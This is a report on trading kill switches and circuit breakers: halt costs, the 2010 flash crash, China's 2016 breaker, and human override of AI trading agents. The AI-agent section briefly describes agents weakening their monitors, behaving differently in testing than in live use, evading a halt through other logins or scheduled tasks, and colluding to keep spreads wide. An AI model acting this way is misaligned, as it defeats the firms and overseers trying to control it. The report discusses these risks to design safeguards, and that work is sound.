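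Larger moves make the hedge out of date. After a $1 rise, each option gains about 56 cents for every further dollar, and the firm needs 560,000 shares. A hedging program buys the extra 60,000, or sells 60,000 if the share falls by $1 instead. If the program stops, the firm loses money whichever way the price moves:

loss ≈ ½ × 60,000 × (price move in dollars)²

Without the hedging program, a $1 move costs $30,000 and a $3 move costs $270,000, because the loss grows with the square of the move. Stopping the program is therefore most expensive in volatile markets, which is also when a firm is most likely to use the kill switch.

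Now suppose the firm's quoting software starts to offer new options too cheaply, and staff need half an hour to repair it. The firm could stop everything, or cancel its quotes but leave the hedging program running, or wind down the position by buying back the options in six equal batches and selling the shares it no longer needs.

| Response | Cost if the share price stays at $50 | Cost if it rises steadily by $3 | Position after half an hour |
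|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Nothing | $270,000 | All the options, with 180,000 shares too few |
| Cancel quotes, keep hedging | Nothing | $45,000 | All the options, hedged |
| Orderly wind-down | $55,000 | $81,000 | None |

The hedging program in this example trades each time the price has moved by 50 cents, and each of those moves costs the firm $7,500. The wind-down cost is based on the firm paying 5 cents per share above the options' value to buy them back and losing 1 cent on each share it sells. Both costs depend on finding people to trade with. If few people were selling the options and the firm had to pay 50 cents per share above their value, the wind-down would cost over $500,000, and the firm would have done better to stop everything and wait.

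Keeping the hedges running is the best choice here only if the hedging program works. If it relied on the same faulty code and sold shares when it should have bought them, the $3 rise would cost about $495,000 instead of $45,000. On those figures, leaving it on is cheaper on average than a full stop if this second fault is less than 50% likely. A runaway hedging program could lose far more, so it needs its own limit. A cap of 200,000 shares would allow the 180,000 that a $3 move requires and still stop a program stuck in a loop.

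CME's kill switch blocks whole sessions, so a firm that sends its quotes and hedges through the same session cannot stop one without stopping the other. To stop them independently, the firm has to set up separate sessions in advance, which is inexpensive.

An exchange's own pauses can also close the market where an options market maker hedges. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, when the exchange pauses a future after a rapid price move, it also stops matching orders in the related options and cancels all resting mass quotes. The options stay paused for a few seconds after the future resumes. Traders can enter, change or cancel ordinary orders during that time, but CME rejects mass quotes. The market maker therefore regains its main hedging market before anyone can trade options with it.

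### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the two US regulators' joint staff report. The summary describes two shortages of buyers, one in index futures and one in individual shares, and pauses had a very different role in each.

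The futures contract was the E-Mini, which follows the S&P 500 share index. Worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The group used an algorithm set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. The sale took 20 minutes. When the group had carried out an earlier sale of this size partly by hand, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

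High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts, then began selling them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. By 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

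CME's automatic "Stop Logic" then paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's algorithm kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly, so the recovery did not depend on the large seller stopping.

Trading in individual shares became more disrupted after the futures had begun to recover. Automated systems at many firms that normally supply buy and sell orders had paused because prices had moved beyond preset thresholds. Staff then had to decide whether to restart them. They did not know whether the prices were real or a data error, or whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with one side of a hedge. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A few firms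 widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or offered to trade smaller amounts, but a significant number left the market. Others switched to manual trading but could cover only some of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

Sell orders kept arriving, including retail investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Many reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market price because they are required to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at one cent and others at $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were still priced within 10% of their 2:40 level.

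Shares in large, familiar companies fell too. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, described the fall in Procter & Gamble's shares in a speech that October, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). The shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, and then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. About $25 million of buying at the 23% discount might have prevented the second drop, but nobody in the market supplied it.

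Orders also moved to places with fewer buyers. Dealers that usually trade against retail customers' orders themselves began sending most of them to the public exchanges, where buyers were already disappearing. There is less evidence that the New York Stock Exchange had a similar effect when it slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported an early theory that these slowdowns had sent orders elsewhere and sped up the fall. Firms told SEC investigators that the slowdowns had worried them as a sign of a volatile market, but had not interfered with where they sent their orders.

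### Why separate pauses hurt and a common pause helped

When a firm pauses its own system, it withdraws its buy orders while other traders' sell orders remain. Suppose ten market makers are each prepared to buy up to 10,000 shares, and other traders want to sell 60,000. If all ten are active, each buys 6,000 and the price may fall only a little. If five have paused, the other five can buy only 50,000, and nobody will buy the last 10,000 at anything like a normal price. The resulting price drop can then trigger pauses at firms that were still trading related shares.

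A pause by the exchange stops the 60,000 sell orders as well. The market makers can check their data without leaving sellers to trade at absurd prices, and new buyers have time to notice the discount. Berman compared the firms' own pauses to a stadium in which half the spectators stand and half sit, when everyone can see only if they all do the same thing.

CME Group said its pause helped the recovery, noting that the E-Mini stopped falling while the underlying shares kept falling steeply. CME was defending its own product, and a single event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. But the timing closely fits CME's account, and the regulators' staff also concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset.

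Stopping everyone was easier in the E-Mini, which trades on one exchange, than in US shares, which trade on many. The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day. The SEC soon approved a pilot scheme that paused a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% within the previous five. The pause was triggered in about a dozen shares over the following months. Pauses still need to match across products. NYSE's later proposals, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, list aligning halts in shares, exchange-traded products and futures as an idea for further study.

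### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016 and suspended it a week later. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes. A move of 7% closed the market for the rest of the day.

The index fell by 5% at 1:12 p.m. on January 4, the first trading day, and trading paused for 15 minutes. At 1:33 the index reached the 7% limit, which closed the market for the day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) described investors rushing to sell before the closure, with volumes at their highest of the day. On January 7 the 5% pause began at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day at 9:58, about a minute after reopening. That evening the Chinese securities regulator suspended the breaker, saying it had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT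 (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

Economists call this rush to trade before a halt the "magnet effect", because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Suppose a fund needs to sell 100,000 shares today and would normally sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon. If the market is close to a threshold that would end trading for the day, the fund may sell all 100,000 at once. When many investors do this, their selling pushes the market to the threshold and causes the halt.

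Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested for the magnet effect in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second data on Chinese index futures. They compared the four days when the breaker was in force with the ten trading days before it. As the index approached the threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, which had not happened in the earlier period. Demand for immediate trades also rose, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly. The probability of an ordinary price fall and general volatility both stayed fairly stable, so a study of those measures alone would have found no magnet effect.

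Four days is a very small sample, and the Chinese market had crashed only months earlier. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao similarly found that the breaker delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. But they studied the same two days, so their results do not show whether the same would hold elsewhere.

Studies of other markets disagree about the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues list three earlier studies, published between 1998 and 2007, that found no effect, and a larger number that found one. Most examined price limits on individual shares, because market-wide halts are rare. One exception is a 2004 study by Goldstein and Kavajecz, which examined the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997 and found behaviour consistent with the effect.

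Investors who fail to sell before CME's five-second pause can sell when it ends, whereas those who fail to sell before a full-day closure like China's have to hold their shares overnight and may expect them to open lower. China also set its thresholds only two percentage points apart, so investors knew after the first pause that the closure was near. The 5% trigger would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, according to Fuller Treacy Money's *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks*. The Chinese case is good evidence against a closure that traders can see coming and want to escape, but it has much less bearing on short pauses.

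### Do kill switches add systemic risk?

Since Knight Capital's losses, some people in the industry have argued that kill switches could make a crisis worse. A trade-press article from the period, *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, reported warnings that regulators' efforts to shut down rogue algorithms could backfire. The events of 2010 suggest how this could happen. A sharp price move could activate several firms' switches, so that those firms stop buying and can no longer hedge. The price would then move further, and the firms still trading would reach their own limits.

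This is convincing when a market price triggers the switch, as it did with the firms' pauses in the flash crash. It is much less convincing when the trigger is a fault inside one firm. If ten market makers each had a 1% chance of a serious fault on a given day, and the faults were unrelated, the chance of five or more stopping on the same day would be about 1 in 40 million. The faults may be related if the firms rent the same AI model, but a shared price threshold would stop firms together even if all their systems were working properly.

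A firm with a faulty trading system can also damage the market by continuing to trade, as Knight did, and cutting it off removes orders that nobody intended to send. A fair comparison weighs the harm from a halt against the harm from continued faulty trading.

AI may weaken market-wide suspensions too. Using a game-theoretic model, Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of liquidity. Firms' systems react quickly and learn from similar data, and firms often gain more from an action when others take it too. A healthy firm may therefore have good reason to sell simply because it expects others to.

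Danielsson and Uthemann accept that trading halts have contained high-frequency volatility, but think halts may not work well enough against AI that anticipates them. This would resemble a faster magnet effect. An agent that expects a closure at 5% might start selling at 4%, and other agents might then start at 3%. The argument concerns market-wide halts, so it is not evidence that a firm's own kill switch adds risk.

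One proposal is to add automatic liquidity facilities, through which a central bank would provide money under conditions set in advance. A halt gives potential buyers time, but they may also need cash. The facilities could reduce forced selling, though a firm that expects to be rescued may take more risk beforehand. VoxEU's *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability* describes related ideas, including direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms.

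OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) records kill switches for AI trading agents, which the Bank is researching, as a possible safeguard against a market meltdown. That research will have to deal with the risk that halting only the agents removes buyers when others are rushing to sell. If AI agents supplied 40% of the buy orders in a share and 40% of the sell orders, halting them would reduce both sides equally. But if the agents were buying while people and fixed-rule algorithms rushed to sell, the halt would remove the buyers and leave the sellers, much as the firms' own pauses did in 2010. A pause covering everyone in the share would avoid this.

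The main reply to the systemic-risk objection is that a firm does not have to stop everything at once. The partial withdrawals and gradual procedures that ESMA allows for could work in stages. A market maker might use these:

1. Reduce the size of its quotes and widen the gap between its buying and selling prices.
2. Stop taking new risk, but keep accepting trades that reduce its position.
3. Cancel all quotes and keep hedging under a strict limit.
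4. Wind down the position.
5. Stop everything, using the full halt sequence.

The early stages leave some of the firm's orders in the market, take time, and rely on software that may be faulty. At Knight's average loss of $10 million a minute, spending 30 seconds on the first stage would cost $5 million. Gradual steps therefore suit a fault that staff have located or one that loses money slowly. If a fault loses money quickly and nobody understands it, the firm should go straight to the last stage. Gradual procedures also help less if every firm takes the same step at the same price, because ten market makers that halve their quotes remove as many orders as five that leave.

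### Deciding when to halt

A firm rarely knows that its system is faulty when it has to decide whether to halt it. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *F* the cost of a false halt, and *L* the loss that a halt would avoid if the fault is real, net of any cost the halt causes.

If the firm halts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the halt is a mistake only when there is no fault. If it carries on, its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Halting is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

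halt when *p* > *F* / (*L* + *F*)

With *F* at $100,000 and *L* at $5 million, the threshold is 100,000 / 5,100,000, or about 2%. The firm would break even if it halted by mistake 50 times for every real fault.

| Situation | Cost of a false halt (*F*) | Loss avoided (*L*) | Halt if the chance of a real fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strategy, fast fault | $100,000 | $5 million | 2% |
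| Options market maker, full stop | $245,000 | $5 million | 4.7% |
| Options market maker, quotes cancelled but hedges running | $20,000 | $5 million | 0.4% |
| Slow fault, with a large position in a volatile market | $1 million | $500,000 | 67% |

Both rows for the market maker include an assumed $20,000 in business lost during half an hour without quotes. A full stop during a $3 price move adds $225,000, the difference between the unhedged loss of $270,000 and the $45,000 that hedging would have cost anyway. A partial halt that keeps the hedges running avoids this added loss, so the firm can reasonably stop quoting earlier and on much weaker evidence.

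Knight's staff could see large positions that they could not explain. Suppose disconnecting the router would have cost the firm $10 million in lost business if there was no fault, and avoided $400 million of losses if there was one. Disconnecting it would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 2.4%, and with unexplained positions of that size, the chance was surely higher.

A low threshold means that most halts will be mistakes. Suppose a system has a serious fault in one of every 1,000 trading hours, and its alarm catches 95% of the faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy hours. Over 100,000 hours, the alarm would catch 95 of the 100 faults and sound falsely 999 times. Each alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real, well above the 2% threshold. Halting every time would cost about $100 million in false halts and avoid $475 million in losses. Staff may still hesitate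 after ten false alarms in a row, particularly if their manager blames them for lost business, so the firm should set the threshold beforehand and protect anyone who follows it.

Checking the alarm first is sometimes better than halting immediately. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and is always right, the chance of a real fault is 10%, and a false halt costs $100,000. Halting at once then costs $90,000 on average. If a real fault would lose $10 million a minute, checking first costs about $333,000 on average, so the firm should halt and investigate afterwards. If the fault would lose $500,000 a minute, checking first costs only about $17,000 on average, so the firm should check before halting.

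The right threshold also changes with market conditions. An options market maker has a low *F* on a quiet afternoon and a much higher one during a crash, when an unhedged position can lose money quickly. It should calculate a threshold for each condition in advance, because the calculation is hard to do well during an incident.

A firm's own calculation leaves out the costs to others. If a market maker supplies half the orders in a thinly traded share, its withdrawal might cost other traders $2 million. Adding that to *F* in the first example raises the threshold from 2% to about 30%. But if faulty trading would also cost others $10 million, *L* rises to $15 million and the threshold falls to about 12%.

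## Human override of AI trading agents

Professional trading firms give AI agents little freedom to trade, although agents do a growing share of other work in finance. A firm can stop an agent's orders with the same kill switch it uses for any algorithm. Deciding when to use it is harder, because an agent can do harm by placing a long series of orders that each look reasonable, for reasons that nobody at the firm can fully explain. Limits and monitoring outside the agent compensate for much of this difficulty, but they work less well when many firms' agents sell at the same time, even if none of the agents is faulty.

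### How much firms let agents do

In its February 2026 review, FMSB found no fully autonomous AI in wholesale trading and knew of no generative AI in direct trading. Its members did not expect to hand supervision of trading to AI in the near term. The review drew on discussions with those members, who would benefit if regulators accepted FMSB's view that AI in trading does not clearly need separate rules. Its account of common practice is probably sound, though firms had little reason to disclose secret strategies.

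Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made a similar point in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), saying that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But she cited the FMSB review for this, so the speech is not independent confirmation.

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The groups overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The survey covers all financial services,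 so these figures do not measure how many firms let an agent send orders.

Survey answers also depend on what each firm calls an agent. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", partly because the term has no clear definition. In November, human traders described agentic traders as "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have a stake in the question, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also judged that agents had only limited use in systemically important functions. The most autonomous trading may therefore be in retail accounts, where Robinhood's customers can already let an agent trade without confirming each order.

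### When no single order is wrong

Suppose a fund gives an agent $10 million to invest and wants no more than 20% of it in technology shares. The agent starts with 15%, or $1.5 million. It keeps finding reasons to buy more, and each day it buys $200,000 more technology shares than it sells, in orders of $20,000. These orders never trigger a limit of $100,000 per order, and a person reviewing any single purchase would find it sensible. If prices stay the same, technology shares make up 35% of the fund after ten days.

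The fund can prevent this with a cap on the total holding, enforced at its gateway. The cap would stop the buying halfway through the third day, after the 25th purchase.

Other kinds of drift, such as an agent starting to make slightly worse choices, do not show up in any one holding. Suppose an agent's daily results normally vary around a benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.2%, and it starts to fall behind by an average of 0.1%, or $10,000, a day. An alert that sounds when the agent falls 0.6% behind in one day would take an average of about 161 trading days to detect the change.

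A running total works much faster. Each day the firm adds the agent's shortfall against the benchmark (a negative number on a good day), subtracts a small allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + today's shortfall − 0.05%)

An alert set to sound when the total passes 1.6% takes about 29 trading days to sound, on average, and cuts the expected loss before then from about $1.6 million to $290,000. Each of the two alerts would give a false alarm about once every three years. These estimates assume that each day's result is independent and follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true of real returns.

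Twenty-nine days is still a long time, so the firm could halve the agent's limits when the total is halfway to the threshold, while someone reviews its trades. This costs little if the agent turns out to be working properly. The benchmark must come from outside the agent, because an agent that chose its own measure of success could drift undetected.

### Decisions that nobody can fully explain

FMSB thinks attempts to explain how complex models reach their decisions will run into practical limits, so firms should concentrate on monitoring what the models produce. Staff can compare a price forecast with the actual price an hour later without knowing how the model made the forecast. Monitoring is less helpful for an agent that invests for months, because staff may have to wait that long to find out whether an odd purchase was right. Firms in the EU also cannot rely on monitoring alone, because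 ESMA expects trading algorithms to be explainable.

An agent can explain its own trades, but a language model can give a convincing reason that played no part in its choice. A person deciding whether to halt the agent should not have to wait for an explanation. Where a mistaken halt costs far less than a real fault, even a 2% chance of a fault can justify stopping, and the chance may well be that high when nobody can explain a large purchase. The firm can demand an explanation before restarting the agent.

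Good records make that later investigation possible. FMSB recommends checking, at a minimum, that a model gives the same output under the same conditions. For a language model, this means keeping the instructions, the data it received, the model version and the resulting orders, so that staff can replay the decision. If the model buys 100 shares in 19 replays and 10,000 in the twentieth, its output is unstable, and a better explanation of the original order will not fix that.

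*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system that flags language-model agents about to do something risky. If it proved reliable, it would warn a firm before the first bad order, whereas most alerts come afterwards. Before connecting such a detector to a kill switch, a firm would need to know how many risky actions it misses and how often it flags harmless ones.

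### Models that change after testing

The model a firm trades with may differ from the version it tested. FMSB gives a hypothetical example of two dealers that trade corporate bonds using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Each dealer's agent continuously adjusts its prices and order sizes in response to the market.

An agent may mistake its own effect on the price for news. It buys, the price rises, and it treats the rise as a reason to buy more, pushing the price up again. It could also learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders execute, which is market manipulation even if nobody designed the agent to do it. FMSB argues that these risks also exist with conventional automated strategies, but concedes that this level of autonomy would make it hard to decide how to test the system and whether its controls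 were reasonably designed.

A firm whose AI agent keeps learning while it trades needs a way to stop the learning without stopping the trading. Freezing the model does this, keeping the agent's quotes and hedges in the market while staff investigate, and suits a slow change in behaviour. If the agent has already learned something harmful, freezing it does not help, and the firm should block its orders.

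For planned updates, the firm can first run the new version alongside the old one, giving it live prices but not sending its orders to the market. If the old version sends 200 orders a day and the new one would send 400, staff know to review the message limits before switching. A parallel run cannot show how the market would respond to the orders, so the next step is a live trial with very low limits. Breeden notes evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing and in real use, which is another reason to keep the limits low at first, even if the new version tests well.

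Going back to the old version carries its own risk. That version takes over a portfolio it did not build, and may send a burst of orders to bring the portfolio in line with its own strategy. The firm should treat the change as a restart, with reduced limits and someone watching.

### Models that belong to someone else

Under ESMA's guidance, a firm must be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's help. But a supplier can also stop the model when the firm wants it to keep running. If the service fails while the agent has 500 open orders and an unfinished hedge, the orders stay in the market and nothing manages the position. The exchange may not notice, because the firm's own gateway is still connected.

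The firm's gateway can watch for the agent's instructions and, if none arrives for 30 seconds during active trading, cancel the agent's orders and pass the position to a simple program that can only hedge or reduce it. That program should run on the firm's own equipment and have its own limits.

A supplier can also update a model overnight, leaving the firm with an agent it has not tested. A contract can require advance notice and let the firm stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. The firm should also run a small set of standard cases every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's, since a contract does not prevent mistakes.

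These measures protect one firm, but if many firms rent the same model, an outage could halt all their agents at once. FMSB lists the failure of shared AI infrastructure as a possible risk to the whole market. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that common technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected. A back-up model from a second supplier helps if the firm has tested it on the positions it would take over.

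### Agents with several logins

A conventional trading algorithm often has a single route to the market, but an AI agent may hold logins for two brokers, a data service and a cloud computer, and may have started tasks on all of them. If a person blocks its orders at one broker, it can keep trading through the other, or a task it scheduled earlier can send an order after everyone believes the agent has stopped.

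The halt therefore needs some extra steps:

1. Block the agent's orders at the gateway and at every broker it can reach.
2. Revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access.
3. End its running and scheduled tasks, including any it has passed to other agents.
4. Cancel its open orders, using a separate login that belongs to a person.

A separate login for staff matters because revoking an agent's credentials does not cancel its orders. If staff use the same credentials to cancel orders, revoking them locks staff out too.

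Revocation may also take time. Some systems continue to accept a token until it expires, even after the firm has closed the account that requested it. An agent that sends a $5,000 order every ten seconds could spend another $450,000 before a 15-minute token expires. A spending limit of $50,000 a day, enforced by the broker, would stop the agent after ten orders. The limit should apply to the whole trading account, since five agents with $50,000 each could spend $250,000. An agent that controls a crypto wallet directly may have no broker to impose a limit.

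Each agent should have its own login with only the access it needs, such as permission to trade but not to withdraw money. Business Quarter reports that firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If three agents share a login, staff cannot tell which one to stop and may have to stop all three.

AI agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them, so a firm should keep the kill switch, its settings and the credentials that operate it out of every agent's reach, including agents that supervise other agents. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose agents include Atlas, which drafts trade ideas, and Sentinel, which checks the portfolio against its risk limits. If both used the same underlying model, a misleading news report could fool both. Sentinel could still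 provide extra warnings, backed by fixed limits that work whether or not it notices a problem.

### The Bank of England's position

Breeden said in June that relying on a person to approve everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". She was speaking about payments and shopping as well as trading, and concluded that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. For trading, the time it takes to approve hundreds of orders one by one supports her view.

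She also asked whether markets needed guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question, along with whether markets that use agents are resilient enough and whether designers could build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. The Bank has not proposed a market-wide switch for AI trading.

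In April Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England was working with international counterparts to understand how agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The committee had criticised the Bank for a "wait-and-see" approach, a criticism the Bank disputed. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026).

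That phrase can mean a developer shutting down its model, a firm stopping its own agent, or an authority halting a market, and each would need a different rule. By November the Financial Policy Committee wanted safeguards to develop in step with the authority and independence that firms give their agents. The principle is sensible, but a firm could not test its systems against it.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would be difficult to design. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and firms would have to decide how to label an order when a model made the forecast and a fixed-rule algorithm did the rest. Some firms would have an incentive to label as few orders as possible. Pausing all traders would avoid this problem, but it would also stop healthy trading.

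### Approving large and unusual orders

Approval is much more practical for a small number of orders. Suppose an agent sends 400 orders a day and two of them are serious mistakes. A person who spent five seconds reviewing each order would take 33 minutes and see 199 sound orders for every bad one. The firm could instead hold only orders above $50,000 and orders in shares the agent has never traded for approval. If that came to 20 orders, including one of the mistakes, the person could spend two minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes.

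The other mistake would go through, so approval has to work alongside automatic limits. The $50,000 threshold should also apply to the agent's total purchases of a share over the day, or the agent could buy $200,000 worth in small orders that nobody sees. Orders that reduce risk should usually be exempt from approval, since delaying a hedge can be expensive in a fast market. If nobody responds, the order should lapse, because otherwise the agent could trade without approval whenever its supervisor is away.

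Waiting for approval costs little for most long-term investments. If the price moves against a $50,000 order by 0.1% during a two-minute review, the delay costs $50. A market maker could lose far more by leaving an outdated price in the market for that long, so this form of approval suits an investment agent much better than one that quotes prices.

The main weakness of human override is the person, who may accept a computer's advice without checking it properly. Psychologists call this tendency "automation bias" and have observed it in pilots and doctors. FMSB gives the hypothetical example of a salesperson who receives AI summaries of a client's history and stops applying their own judgement, though it notes that people over-rely on other tools too. In a real case from trading, a Citigroup trader made a mistaken sale in 2022 after overriding warnings without reading them all.

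The Citigroup system was advising the trader to stop, so the case is better evidence that people easily click through warnings than that they readily trust an AI's recommendations. Both habits would make human approval of an agent's orders a weaker safeguard. A very good agent could make the problem worse, because a person who has approved hundreds of sensible orders in a row gets little practice at spotting a bad one.

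The approval screen could be designed so that the person enters the value they expect before seeing the agent's figure, and the system holds the order if the two differ widely. Citigroup's trader would have entered $58 million, which the system could have compared with the $444 billion basket. When the agent proposes a trade the person didn't expect, they have no figure in mind, so they could instead enter the largest loss they would accept, and the system could compare it with the order's risk.

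A firm can measure how well its staff review trades by occasionally adding deliberate mistakes to the approval queue and blocking them from reaching the market. If staff catch 12 out of 20, the firm should assume that they will miss roughly 40% of real mistakes, and set its automatic limits accordingly.

### Many agents that react alike

Suppose 200 funds each use an agent, and bad news leads every agent to sell $2 million of the same bond. Each sale is within its fund's limits and follows the agent's instructions. The person overseeing each agent sees an ordinary response to bad news and has no reason to stop it. Together the agents sell $400 million, which could be far more than buyers will take near the current price.

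The agents do not have to act identically for this to matter. Suppose each agent's net trade in the bond varies from day to day with a standard deviation of $2 million. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' trades, the standard deviation of the total is:

$2 million × √(200 + 200 × 199 × ρ)

| Correlation between agents (ρ) | Standard deviation of each agent's trade | Standard deviation of the total |
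|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $28 million |
| 0.05 | $2 million | $94 million |
| 0.2 | $2 million | $181 million |
| 1 | $2 million | $400 million |

A correlation of just 0.2 makes the total more than six times as variable, but each firm's own records look the same. A firm could therefore monitor its own agent perfectly and have no warning of the change. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's committee also recognised that agents could put pressure on the financial system even if each did what its designers intended.

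Trading agents may sell together because they share models. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the case of traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). But agents built on different models could also sell together if their owners all told them to reduce risk after a 5% fall. Putting a model's name on each order would help an exchange find agents that share a model, but not agents that only share similar instructions.

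Agents could also collude. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, included this among the risks. Two market-making agents might each learn that narrowing the gap between their buying and selling prices only leads the other to do the same, so both keep the gap wide. Each firm would see steady profits, which rarely prompt anyone to use a kill switch.

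No organisation has all the information needed to spot these patterns. A firm knows its agent's instructions, the supplier knows who rents the model, and the exchange knows the orders on its own venue. A supervisor could combine this information, but probably too slowly to stop a sudden fall. Its findings would be more useful for setting limits in advance, such as requiring more cash from funds whose agents tend to sell together.

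### What simulations have found

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study how AI agents manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which researchers will compare agents based on language models with simulated managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. The researchers want to learn how the agents interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

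The project also covers behaviour under stress and possible ways to influence it. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report, but in late November 2026 the project was still under way and BIS had published no results. Because Logos concerns portfolio managers, it should be more informative about many funds selling together than about a runaway order or a market maker that fails within seconds.

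*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports experiments in simpler markets, where language models did not reliably produce the large price bubbles that human traders create in similar experiments. The models were more consistent than people and closer to textbook rationality. That is reassuring about bubbles, but consistency could be a disadvantage if thousands of agents respond to the same bad news in the same way.

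Researchers have also run a classic laboratory test of herding on language models. Participants take turns trading an asset, and each sees the earlier trades and receives a private clue to the asset's value. Those who herd ignore their own clue and follow the majority. The models relied mainly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than people had. But when researchers explicitly told the models to maximise profit, they could be led to herd in situations where following others was profitable.

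This test measures whether agents copy each other when their private information differs. Central banks worry most that real agents may read the same headlines and reach the same conclusion without copying anyone, and the test provides little evidence about that case. The simulated participants also used the average response of four language models, which hides differences between the models and cannot show what happens when one model dominates the market.

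A market-wide rule based on how one type of AI agent behaves could work badly for another. In simulations of investors deciding whether to withdraw their money, agents that learned by trial and error coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language-model agents understood the structure of the game better but formed different beliefs about it, which made the outcome harder to predict.

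## Whether halt requirements move trading to other venues

A kill switch requirement is unlikely to drive a large trading firm to another market, because the switch costs very little per dollar traded and slightly worse prices elsewhere would cost much more. A rule that a person must approve every order could well drive fast traders away, because their strategies would no longer work. Nobody appears to have measured how a halt requirement alone affects where trading takes place, so the evidence has to come from studies of other market rules.

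### Who argues that trading will leave

The argument that regulation can drive trading elsewhere is older than AI trading. Years ago, SIA, a former trade association for US securities firms, told the SEC that regulators must keep re-examining US rules to avoid driving investors and firms offshore.

In the strongest version of the argument, a new rule makes trading more expensive or slower in one market, and the most active firms leave first because they can easily send their orders elsewhere. With fewer orders left in the book, prices get worse for everyone who stayed, and more firms leave. Trading ends up where the home regulator can neither see nor stop the orders, so a rule meant to make automated trading safer leaves it less supervised.

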